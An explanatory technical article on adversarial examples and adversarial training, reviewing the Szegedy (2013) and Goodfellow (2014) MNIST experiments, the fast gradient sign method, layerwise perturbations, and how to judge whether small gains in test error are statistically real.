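# Training classifiers on adversarial examples: the Szegedy and Goodfellow proposals and how far they carry over to language models

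## Adversarial examples, regularisation and what "improving a classifier" can mean

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual illustration is a photograph with a faint added pattern that a person doesn't notice but that changes the model's answer. Researchers had fooled simple spam filters in a similar way by 2004, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found such inputs for every image-recognition network they tried. They also proposed adversarial training, which means training a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples made against it, either alone or mixed with ordinary examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reduced the computation this required in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by using a one-step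 attack, the fast gradient sign method.

Both papers reported that adversarial training on images of handwritten digits also lowered the error on unaltered digits, a benefit that does not follow from the idea itself. The later consensus is that the method usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data, as the US standards institute, NIST (2025), says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The claim that adversarial training makes a model more accurate on ordinary inputs is therefore separate from the claim that it makes a model harder to fool, and a result can support either one without the other.

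### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For a greyscale image, the input x is a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier for it takes 784 numbers and returns one of ten digits. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer gives a probability for every label, and the network returns the most probable one.

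The loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. In supervised learning, a developer supplies labelled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. For each small batch of examples, the algorithm computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

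The same calculation (backpropagation) also yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Here the weights stay fixed and the slopes belong to the pixels. Ordinary training has no use for these slopes, but an attacker does. Take an image of only three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and suppose the gradient at that point is (2, −0.5, 1). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 then raises the loss by about 0.2, and brightening the second pixel by 0.1 lowers it by about 0.05. (Only "about", because the slopes themselves change as the pixels do.)

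### Overfitting and its standard remedies

A low loss on the training examples doesn't show that a network will do well on new inputs, since a large enough network can memorise the examples. Developers therefore hold back a test set that plays no part in training, and use the error on it to estimate the error on new inputs from the same source. They also hold back a validation set for choosing settings such as the length of training, because choosing them by the test error would bias that estimate.

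A model overfits when it fits its training data more closely than the underlying pattern, so its training error is typically well below its error on held-out data. It underfits when even the training error stays high. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates overfitting with a model that computes a weighted sum of the readings from two thermometers placed side by side. Because the readings are nearly equal, weights of 1 and 1 give nearly the same output as weights of 501 and −499. But the second pair multiplies the tiny difference between the readings by about 500. If that difference happens to track the noise in a small training sample, training will favour the larger weights, which will predict poorly on new readings.

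A regulariser is anything added to training that reduces overfitting. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for the sensible pair of weights above and 500,002 for the absurd pair, so even a very small penalty is enough to make training favour the sensible pair. In plain gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, hence the name. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, to stop the network from depending on a few units acting together. At test time all the units are on. Data augmentation, also common, adds altered copies of the training examples with their labels, such as digits shifted by a pixel or two.

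How much a regulariser seems to help depends on the baseline. The same textbook chapter trains a model with 200 weights on 300 examples, in four software frameworks. The final validation loss is between 1.08 and 1.80 without weight decay, and between 0.75 and 1.04 with it. Little of this gain remains if the baseline is stopped at the right moment, because the unpenalised model had already reached 0.81 to 1.03 after two or three passes through the data, before it began to overfit. A poorly tuned baseline will exaggerate the benefit of a new regulariser in the same way.

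Regularisers help only when a model overfits. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes that image and text classifiers can often reach zero training error, in which case further gains can come only from reducing overfitting. Extra constraints harm a model that underfits, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training also makes underfitting worse.

### How small is a small change?

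The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the common formal definition. An altered input x′ is adversarial if its distance from the original x is below a bound ε and the model's answers on the two differ. The bound ε, called the perturbation budget, limits how much the attacker may change the input.

This definition does not include the true label, so if the model was already wrong about x, a small change may even correct the prediction. More importantly, the definition relies on the assumption that the altered input still deserves the original label, a condition called label preservation. For images, the small budget ensures this, assuming that nobody would call a 3 anything else after a change too faint to notice.

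Two measures of distance are widely used. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, like ordinary distance in space. Here are three ways of altering the three-pixel image, with the rise in loss that its gradient predicts.

| Change to the pixels | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | Rise in loss (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
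| (+0.10, −0.10, +0.10) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| (+0.15, 0, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| (+0.10, +0.10, −0.10) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

A maximum-norm budget of 0.12 allows the change in the top row but not the one in the middle row. A Euclidean budget of 0.16 does the reverse. The difference between the two kinds of budget grows with image size. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1, for example, gives a maximum norm of 0.1 but a Euclidean norm of 2.8. Readers therefore need to know both the norm and the pixel scale to interpret a budget.

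The top row shows the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the bottom row, each pixel moves just as far, but the signs are chosen without regard to the gradient, and the effect is a seventh as large. Averaged over all eight combinations of signs, the predicted effect is zero. A careful study therefore includes a noise control, a comparison run that replaces the adversarial perturbation with a random one of similar size. If random noise improves the classifier just as much, the improvement did not come from making the perturbation adversarial.

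### Text: tokens and embeddings

Unlike pixels, words cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up each token's embedding in a table that holds one vector of real numbers per vocabulary entry. The rest of the network computes with these embeddings. Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of text, which needs no human labels. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative.

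The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, so an attacker or a trainer can perturb them just as they would pixels. But the perturbed vector will almost never be the embedding of any token, so no one could type the resulting input. Embedding-space training uses these vectors anyway. Input-space training keeps to readable text, for example by swapping words for synonyms, so it must search among discrete substitutions. Labels are also harder to preserve in input-space training, because a tiny edit can reverse the meaning of a text. Deleting "not" from "not a dull film" turns praise into a complaint. A model should change its answer in that case, and training it to keep the old one would teach it something false.

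### Two ways of using adversarial examples in training

Adversarial examples can be added to the training set as extra labelled data. Someone produces altered inputs and copies the labels from the originals, or has people check them. This is a form of data augmentation. Shifted digits, a more usual form, imitate variation that a test set will contain, whereas adversarial digits, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, are unlikely to occur naturally and serve to expose flaws in the model. The method works with any source of altered inputs, including people who write trick questions by hand. The examples need to be replaced as training continues, because those that fooled the model at the start may no longer fool it later.

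The alternative is to write the attack into the training objective. At every step the algorithm computes a fresh perturbation r against the current weights and lowers a weighted sum,

α J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) J(θ, x + r, y),

where α sets the share of the ordinary loss. No stored collection exists, and the examples keep pace with the model. The added term need not use labels at all. Virtual adversarial training penalises the change in the model's output under the small perturbation that changes it most, and this works on unlabelled inputs as well.

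The two overlap. Training on new adversarial examples at every step, mixed equally with ordinary ones, is equivalent to using the formula with α = 0.5. Interpreting a result requires knowing whether the perturbations were recomputed as the model changed, and whether they produced inputs that could exist.

### Three results that go by the name of improvement

The simplest measure of improvement is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs from the same source as the training data that the model classifies correctly. Clean error is the share it gets wrong. A regulariser in the ordinary sense improves clean accuracy.

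Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs from a different source, for example restaurant reviews for a model trained on film reviews. The usual theory does not cover this case. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* states that if the distribution may shift between training and testing, nothing follows about generalisation without a further assumption. A gain in out-of-distribution accuracy can be real and useful even if clean accuracy stays the same or drops.

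Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under a stated attack. The figure applies only to that attack and its budget, because a stronger attack within the same budget can only lower it. Projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the permitted region after each one, usually finds errors that a one-step attack misses. NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against better ones; a single study defeated 13 of them.

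Many papers on text instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack changes the model's answer to a wrong one. A lower rate is better for the defender, but it can mislead when reported alone. If a model has a clean accuracy of 90%, and an attack on the inputs it gets right succeeds 20% of the time, its robust accuracy is 72%. A second model with a clean accuracy of 80% and an attack success rate of 10% also has a robust accuracy of 72%. The second model's attack success rate is half the first's, but it answers no more attacked inputs correctly and is less accurate on clean ones.

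### When a small difference in errors counts

Many of the reported gains in clean accuracy are fractions of a percentage point, so chance could plausibly explain them. Another test sample of the same size would have given a somewhat different number of errors. When errors are rare, the standard deviation of an error count e is close to √e. For two models with e₁ and e₂ errors on test sets of equal size, the standard deviation of the difference is about √(e₁ + e₂). Twice this standard deviation is a reasonable minimum for a noticeable difference.

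If one classifier makes 160 errors on 10,000 test items and another makes 120, their error rates are 1.6% and 1.2%. The standard deviation of the difference is √(160 + 120), or about 16.7, so the gap of 40 errors is 2.4 standard deviations and probably real, though not certain. On 1,000 items, the same error rates would give 16 and 12 errors, and a difference of 4 with a standard deviation of 5.3 would be no evidence of a real difference between the classifiers.

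The rule assumes that the two error counts are independent, which is usually too cautious because two models tested on the same items tend to get the same hard ones wrong. A paired comparison is more sensitive. McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends for comparing two classifiers, uses only the items that exactly one model gets wrong. If the first model alone gets b items wrong and the second alone gets c wrong, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.841 is significant at the customary 5% level. If the two models in the example share 90 errors, then b = 70, c = 30, and the statistic is 15.2. If they shared none, it would be 5.4 with the same error rates. The test requires both models' results on each item, so a reader who has only two percentages cannot run it.

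Small test sets can also hide a real improvement or exaggerate its size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes a case where one model really is 2 percentage points better than another. With 500 test items, McNemar's test detects the gap only about a quarter of the time, and the experiments that detect it overstate it by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the chance of detection rises to nearly 80%.

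All of these calculations take the two trained networks as given. But training involves chance, because a random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the examples and the units that dropout switches off. Another seed yields a different network with a different score. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found substantial differences in test score between repeated training runs on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although the networks would have differed little on the whole population of images behind the test set. A lucky run can therefore be mistaken for a better method, and adding test items does not show how other seeds would have turned out. To find that out, researchers have to train each version several times and compare the averages.

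## Szegedy et al., 2013: a pool of adversarial examples mixed into MNIST training

Szegedy and colleagues devoted most of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* to finding and studying adversarial examples. They described the training experiment briefly and called it preliminary, but it is the origin of the claim that training on such examples makes a classifier more accurate on ordinary inputs. One small network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2% on unaltered MNIST digits, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone.

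### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The attack starts from an image x and a wrong label l that the attacker chooses. It searches for the perturbation r with the smallest Euclidean norm such that the model classifies x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. It has no budget ε, unlike the fast gradient sign method, which fixes the size of the perturbation in advance, whatever label the model then assigns.

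The first condition is all or nothing, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a sum instead,

c |r| + J(θ, x + r, l),

with the pixels still confined to the range from 0 to 1. The loss here refers to the wrong label, so lowering it makes the wrong label more probable. The constant c sets how much each unit of distance costs.

To see what c does, suppose a classifier takes a single pixel x as input and assigns the label "light" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))). It answers "light" when x is above 0.5 and "dark" when x is below. The original pixel is 0.3, and the attacker wants the classifier to answer "light".

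| c | Change r that minimises the sum | New pixel | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.300 | dark |
| 7 | 0.115 | 0.415 | dark |
| 4.9 | 0.204 | 0.504 | light |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.720 | light |

If c is too large, the pixel doesn't move far enough, and if c is too small, it moves much further than necessary. The smallest successful change comes from a value just under 5, which the attack has to find by trial. For a version with the distance squared, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe this part of the search as solving the whole minimisation repeatedly with different values of c, for example by bisection.

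For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. This allows better steps than plain gradient descent. The box constraint keeps each pixel within its range. With a convex loss, as in the one-pixel example, the procedure would find the smallest perturbation exactly. A neural network's loss is not convex in its input, so the attack finds a small perturbation but not necessarily the smallest.

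*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) timed Szegedy et al.'s attack on a laptop at more than 2 seconds per image for a small MNIST network, against 10 milliseconds for the one-step fast gradient sign method. At those speeds, generating one adversarial example for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images would take over 33 hours with Szegedy et al.'s attack and 10 minutes with the fast gradient sign method. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Szegedy et al.'s attack took over 50 seconds per image, or about a month for 50,000 training images. The examples also go out of date as the network trains, so they have to be generated more than once. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) concludes that the attack's slowness made adversarial training almost impossible on large datasets.

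### Why the examples might be worth training on

Szegedy and colleagues had reason to expect that training on adversarial examples would improve ordinary accuracy, because many of the examples they made against one network also fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers or different initial weights. They also split the MNIST training set in half and trained networks on each half. Examples made against a network trained on one half were still hard for a network trained on the other, although the effect was considerably weaker.

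Adversarial examples that fool several networks suggest a weakness in what networks generally learn from such data, rather than an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues inferred that training on these examples might improve generalisation. That inference is loose, because networks could share a weakness on inputs that never appear in a test set, and removing it would not improve clean accuracy.

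Szegedy et al. also compared the scheme to hard-negative mining, a computer vision technique in which developers run a partly trained model over the training data, pick out the examples it gets badly wrong, and train it further with more emphasis on those. Both methods choose training examples based on the model's current weaknesses, whereas ordinary data augmentation draws shifts and distortions from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the model has already learned. But hard-negative mining selects real examples with real labels, while the adversarial search creates new inputs and so depends on the original label still being correct for them.

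### A separate pool for every layer

The network had two hidden layers of 100 units each and an output layer of ten, or about 90,000 parameters. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and mixed it into the original training set throughout training. They continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples made against the current network. A pool is a sensible compromise when examples take a lot of computation to make, because each one can be used for many training steps before it is replaced. Szegedy and colleagues also used weight decay, but not dropout.

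This description leaves out a detail that Szegedy et al. called subtle but essential. They got improvements only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of the network's layers. The first layer, for example, turns an image into 100 numbers. They searched for a small change to those numbers that made the rest of the network misclassify the image, then added the altered numbers to that layer's pool with the image's correct label. These examples train all the layers above the first, but they can't train the first layer itself because it didn't produce them. Each layer had its own pool, and training alternated between the layers.

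Adversarial examples for the higher layers seemed significantly more useful than those for the input or the lower layers. So the result that later papers cite in support of training on altered images came partly from training on altered layer outputs. These outputs need not correspond to any image, just as the perturbed word embeddings that Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow later used for film reviews need not correspond to any word.

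It is unclear why the hidden layers should matter, and the finding has not held up everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues usually found it better to perturb only the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also perturbed only images when they trained four finished networks for five more passes on adversarial examples. They used DeepFool, their faster search for a near-minimal perturbation, which treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats. Test error on MNIST fell from 1.7% to 1.5% for a fully connected network and from 1% to 0.8% for a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. On 10,000 test images, those gaps are only 1.1 and 1.5 standard deviations. Test error for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 fell from 22.6% to 20.0%, which is about four standard deviations and much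 harder to attribute to chance in the test sample.

The size of the perturbation seems to have mattered in that experiment. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead used fast gradient sign perturbations large enough to fool the original network on 90% of images, the two MNIST errors rose to 4.9% and 4.4%. They suggest that the larger perturbations produced images unlike anything in the test data, and sometimes changed which digit the image showed.

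### How much better was the network?

| Training of the 100-100-10 network | Test error | Errors on 10,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.6% | 160 |
| Weight decay and layerwise adversarial examples | below 1.2% | fewer than 120 |
| Carefully applied dropout | about 1.3% | about 130 |

The difference between adversarial training and weight decay is 2.4 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, and is probably real. The difference between adversarial training and dropout is about 10 errors, with a standard deviation of √(130 + 120), or 15.8, which is no evidence that either method is better. For that difference to reach two standard deviations, the adversarially trained network would have needed fewer than 100 errors, an error rate below 1%.

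A paired test could still find the difference from dropout significant, but only if the two networks made nearly the same mistakes. With 130 and 120 errors, McNemar's statistic passes 3.841, the 5% threshold, only if the networks share at least 115 of them. Two networks trained in such different ways are unlikely to agree that closely, and Szegedy and colleagues did not publish the overlap. They also did not report how many seeds they tried, the size of the pool, or the share replaced at each update, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly from their description.

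The comparison with dropout also matters because Szegedy and colleagues did not train a network on random perturbations of similar size. They compared random and adversarial perturbations only on trained networks, which still classified 51% of digits correctly under random noise that left them hardly readable, but none under much smaller adversarial perturbations. This shows that adversarial perturbations are better at fooling a network, but not that they are better to train on. Dropout is the closest the experiment has to a noise control, because it disturbs the hidden layers at random, though its disturbances are of a different kind and not matched in size. The dropout network made about 30 fewer errors than the one with weight decay alone, and the adversarially trained network made just over 40 fewer. The published numbers therefore can't rule out that much of the gain over weight decay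 came simply from disturbing the hidden layers.

The evidence is also narrow. Szegedy and colleagues attacked large image classifiers, but they reported an error rate for only one adversarially trained network, this small one with no convolutional layers. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that nobody had shown the procedure to beat dropout on a state-of-the-art benchmark, partly because the attack took too much computation for extensive experiments.

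### Was it harder to fool?

The error rates that Szegedy and colleagues reported for their proposal are on unaltered digits. They did not report how the trained network did against new adversarial examples made for its final weights. Later accounts, including *Adversarial Examples*, nevertheless present the proposal as a way to make models more robust. Reading-group slides from November 2014, later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, raise the doubt that training might only be shifting the adversarial examples around.

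In the *DeepFool* experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained MNIST networks on near-minimal perturbations, then ran new attacks on the updated networks. The perturbations needed to cause a wrong answer were about 50% larger than before this training. In that case, the adversarial examples had moved further from the original images but had not disappeared.

### Layerwise training in deeper networks

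Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues (2018) say in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* that alternating between layers, each with its own pool and its own slow search, becomes infeasible in even moderately deep networks. Their method replaces the search with the loss gradients that training already computes at every layer, so it needs almost no extra computation. It stores the signs of these gradients for one batch of images and adds them, multiplied by a small constant, to the layer outputs for the next batch.

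The stored gradients belong to other images, so they may not be adversarial for the current one. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested this on a normally trained network. Perturbing every layer this way cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7%, while perturbing only the input had a negligible effect.

The method worked well as a regulariser. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it raised the accuracy of three networks by 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points, averaged over five runs. One of them reached 72.3% with layerwise perturbations, 70.5% with dropout, and 73.1% with both. The 1.8-point gap between the first two is nearly three standard deviations on 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, the same network reached 92.7% with layerwise perturbations and 92.5% with dropout, which is no real difference.

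Another experiment on CIFAR-10, without dropout or data augmentation, compared perturbing the input with perturbing the hidden layers. The attack in the last column is the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 34.7% |
| One-step perturbation of the input | 88.7% | 77.1% |
| One-step perturbation of the hidden layers | 90.9% | 69.9% |
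| Stored gradients at the hidden layers | 91.2% | 68.4% |

Perturbing the hidden layers gave higher clean accuracy but less resistance to attack than perturbing the input. The drop from 89.4% to 88.7% is too small to count as evidence by itself, but the gains in the last two rows are more than three standard deviations. A many-step attack would probably lower every figure in the last column.

The finding about higher layers also received some support. As Sankaranarayanan and colleagues extended the perturbations from the first layers to deeper ones, accuracy rose from 89.5% to 91.3%, with most of the gain coming from the deeper layers. But each step added layers without removing any, so the gain could have come from perturbing deeper layers or from perturbing more of them. The experiment also repeats the main omission of 2013, because Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not report training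 a network with random perturbations of its layers. They did show that such perturbations hardly disturb a trained network.

Later researchers have mostly looked for the right layers to perturb. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) argues that adversarial training at every layer takes too much time, and proposes an analysis to identify the critical layers. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation and Normalization for Visual Recognition* (2021), from the University of Texas at Austin and Microsoft, reports consistent gains on ordinary images in classification, object detection and segmentation (labelling each pixel of an image). Perturbing particular layers gave the best results. The method also mixes statistics of the perturbed layer outputs into the clean outputs, so its gains do not come from layerwise adversarial examples alone.

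## Goodfellow et al., 2014: the fast gradient sign method as a training objective on MNIST

Goodfellow et al. replaced Szegedy et al.'s slow search with a single gradient calculation, which is fast enough to make new adversarial examples at every training step. On MNIST, training on these examples lowered a dropout network's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782%. Error under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, a drop far too large to be chance. The gain on clean digits is only 10 to 36 images in 10,000, depending on the baseline, and later experiments suggest that random noise could have produced much of it.

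### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier researchers had attributed the vulnerability to extreme nonlinearity. The paper begins with a classifier that has no hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the products and a constant b to get a score, w·x + b. A positive score means the label +1 and a negative score means −1. The margin is the score times the correct label, so it is positive when the classifier is right.

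An attacker who can change each input by at most ε can move every input in the direction that lowers the margin. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, these changes add up to lower the margin by ε × m × n.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, every weight has size 0.1, and the clean margin is 2. With ε = 0.25, the worst-case shift is 0.25 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.5. The margin drops to −0.5, so the answer is wrong. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), rises from 0.127 to 0.974.

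If each input instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the changes cancel. The resulting shift in the margin has a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.25, a tenth of the worst case, and is as likely to be positive as negative. The average loss under this noise is about 0.130, hardly more than without noise.

The worst-case shift grows in proportion to n, while the random shift grows only in proportion to √n. With the same weights and MNIST's 784 inputs, the worst-case shift is 19.6 and the random shift is 0.7. A tiny change to each pixel can therefore have a large effect on the output.

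The calculation assumes that the weights stay the same size as inputs are added. In practice, developers usually start a network with smaller weights when its units have more inputs, which weakens the effect of dimension. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, vulnerability to small perturbations grows with the square root of the number of inputs rather than linearly, so larger images are still easier to attack.

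### One step along the signs of the gradient

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that developers design them to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the loss is nearly linear around an image, the most damaging perturbation within a maximum-norm budget is

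η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. This method, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. They defended this clearly visible change by arguing that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily.

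A logistic regression model, which has no hidden layers, misclassified 1.6% of clean images of 3s and 7s and 99% of attacked ones. The attack is exact for this model because its score is linear. A maxout network, in which each unit computes several weighted sums and passes on the largest, was tested on all ten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. The attack's success on a deep network is evidence for the linear explanation, since a single step in a straight line would be much less reliable if the loss were highly nonlinear.

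### The attack inside the training loss

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked loss,

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

The equal weighting (α = 0.5) was a first guess that worked well enough for them not to try any other.

The added computation is modest. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, estimate that a simple implementation roughly doubles the training time.

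The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the most damaging perturbation changes with the weights. Gradient descent cannot account for this change because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried attacks with usable derivatives, such as adding a multiple of the gradient, but these regularised the network much less. They suggested the resulting examples may have been too easy.

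### Why it acts as a penalty on the gradient

For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately the sum of each pixel's change times its slope. Under FGSM, each of these products is ε times the absolute value of the slope. Therefore

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + ε ‖∇ₓJ‖₁,

where the L1 norm ‖∇ₓJ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Half of the clean loss plus half of this comes to

J(θ, x, y) + (ε/2) ‖∇ₓJ‖₁.

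To first order, the mixed objective is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the input gradient. For the three-pixel image used earlier, with the gradient (2, −0.5, 1), the L1 norm is 3.5, and ε = 0.1 adds 0.175 to the loss. Training can reduce this term only by making the loss flatter around the training images. This could plausibly reduce overfitting, because a test image that resembles a training image is more likely to get the same answer.

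Lyu and colleagues worked out the corresponding penalty for other limits on the perturbation. Limiting its Euclidean norm leads to a penalty on the Euclidean norm of the gradient, while limiting the sum of the absolute pixel changes leads to a penalty on the largest absolute entry of the gradient, since an attacker would change only the corresponding pixel.

Holding the perturbation fixed might seem to spoil this argument, but Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, showed that it doesn't. With ∇θ for the gradient with respect to the weights, the update follows

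∇θJ(x) + ½ [∇θJ(x + η) − ∇θJ(x)].

The bracket is the change in the weight gradient when the image moves by η. To first order, it equals ε times the weight gradient of ‖∇ₓJ‖₁. Training with the shortcut therefore applies the gradient penalty without computing second derivatives.

The approximation is poor at ε = 0.25, the perturbation size used on MNIST. In the example with 100 inputs, the L1 norm of the input gradient is 1.19, so the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.30, but it actually rises by 0.85. At ε = 0.025, the predicted rise is 0.030 and the actual rise is 0.033. The gradient penalty explains why adversarial training regularises, but it can badly underestimate the strength of the effect.

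### Logistic regression and L1 weight decay

For logistic regression, no approximation is necessary. The loss on a clean example with label y (either +1 or −1) is softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z). The worst perturbation is −yε sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The loss on the attacked example is therefore

softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

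Goodfellow and colleagues printed a slightly different formula, softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is right only for y = +1. For y = −1, the weight term becomes negative, so the attack would lower the loss instead of raising it. The error doesn't affect their argument. Zuo (2018), in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, gives a version for labels 0 and 1 that keeps the correct sign for both.

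The adversarial training formula resembles L1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, except that its weight term is inside the softplus, so the term's effect depends on the margin. The table below shows the extra loss from each method for the classifier with 100 weights of size 0.1, with ε = λ = 0.25.

| Clean margin | Extra loss from the attack | L1 weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.38 | 2.5 |
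| 2 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |

Once the model classifies an example with a large margin, the attack can no longer raise the loss much, so the adversarial penalty almost vanishes. The L1 weight decay penalty still applies in full, however well the model does.

In the top row, the model is wrong even without an attack, and the adversarial penalty is nearly as large as weight decay, which is why adversarial training makes underfitting worse. Scaling up the weights doesn't help. Doubling w and b doubles the clean margin from 2 to 4, but it also doubles the worst-case shift from 2.5 to 5, so the margin under attack falls from −0.5 to −1. The penalty fades only if the model can reach a clean margin above ε‖w‖₁. If the model is too simple for this, training tends to shrink its weights and worsen its fit to the clean examples.

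L1 weight decay overestimates the effect of an attack even more when a network has several outputs, because it penalises each output as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer of a maxout network was already too large, and training error stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but didn't regularise it. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, which is a hundred times the 0.0025 coefficient.

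Zuo analysed the same penalty for one-layer models with a large training sample. The penalty's effective strength is proportional to the average size of the model's errors, so it adapts to how noisy the labels are. When positive and negative errors do not balance out across the inputs, the penalty also adds a bias that L1 weight decay lacks, and Zuo leaves open whether this bias helps or harms. These results assume that ε shrinks as the training set grows, so they provide little evidence about a fixed ε as large as 0.25.

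### The error on clean digits

The main experiments used fully connected maxout networks with dropout, on the version of MNIST that gives a network no information about which pixels are neighbours. Goodfellow and colleagues started with 240 units per layer and then increased this to 1,600, which made the network overfit slightly without adversarial training.

Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the rule for when to stop training. The original maxout experiment stopped once the validation error had gone 100 passes through the data without improving. With adversarial training, the error on clean validation images became nearly flat, but the error on attacked ones did not, so they used the attacked error to choose the number of passes. They then retrained on all 60,000 training images.

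| Network | Adversarial training | Test error | Errors on 10,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 units per layer | no | 0.94% | 94 |
| 240 units per layer | yes | 0.84% | 84 |
| 1,600 units per layer | no | 1.14% | 114 |
| 1,600 units per layer | yes | 0.782% | about 78 |

The last row is an average of five runs with different random seeds. Four of them reached 0.77% and one reached 0.83%, so the result did not depend on one favorable seed.

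For the smaller network, the difference of 10 errors is only 0.7 standard deviations (√(94 + 84) is 13.3), which is very weak evidence. A paired test would reach the 5% threshold only if the two networks shared at least 79 of the 84 errors. For the larger network, the difference of 36 errors is 2.6 standard deviations and is probably real.

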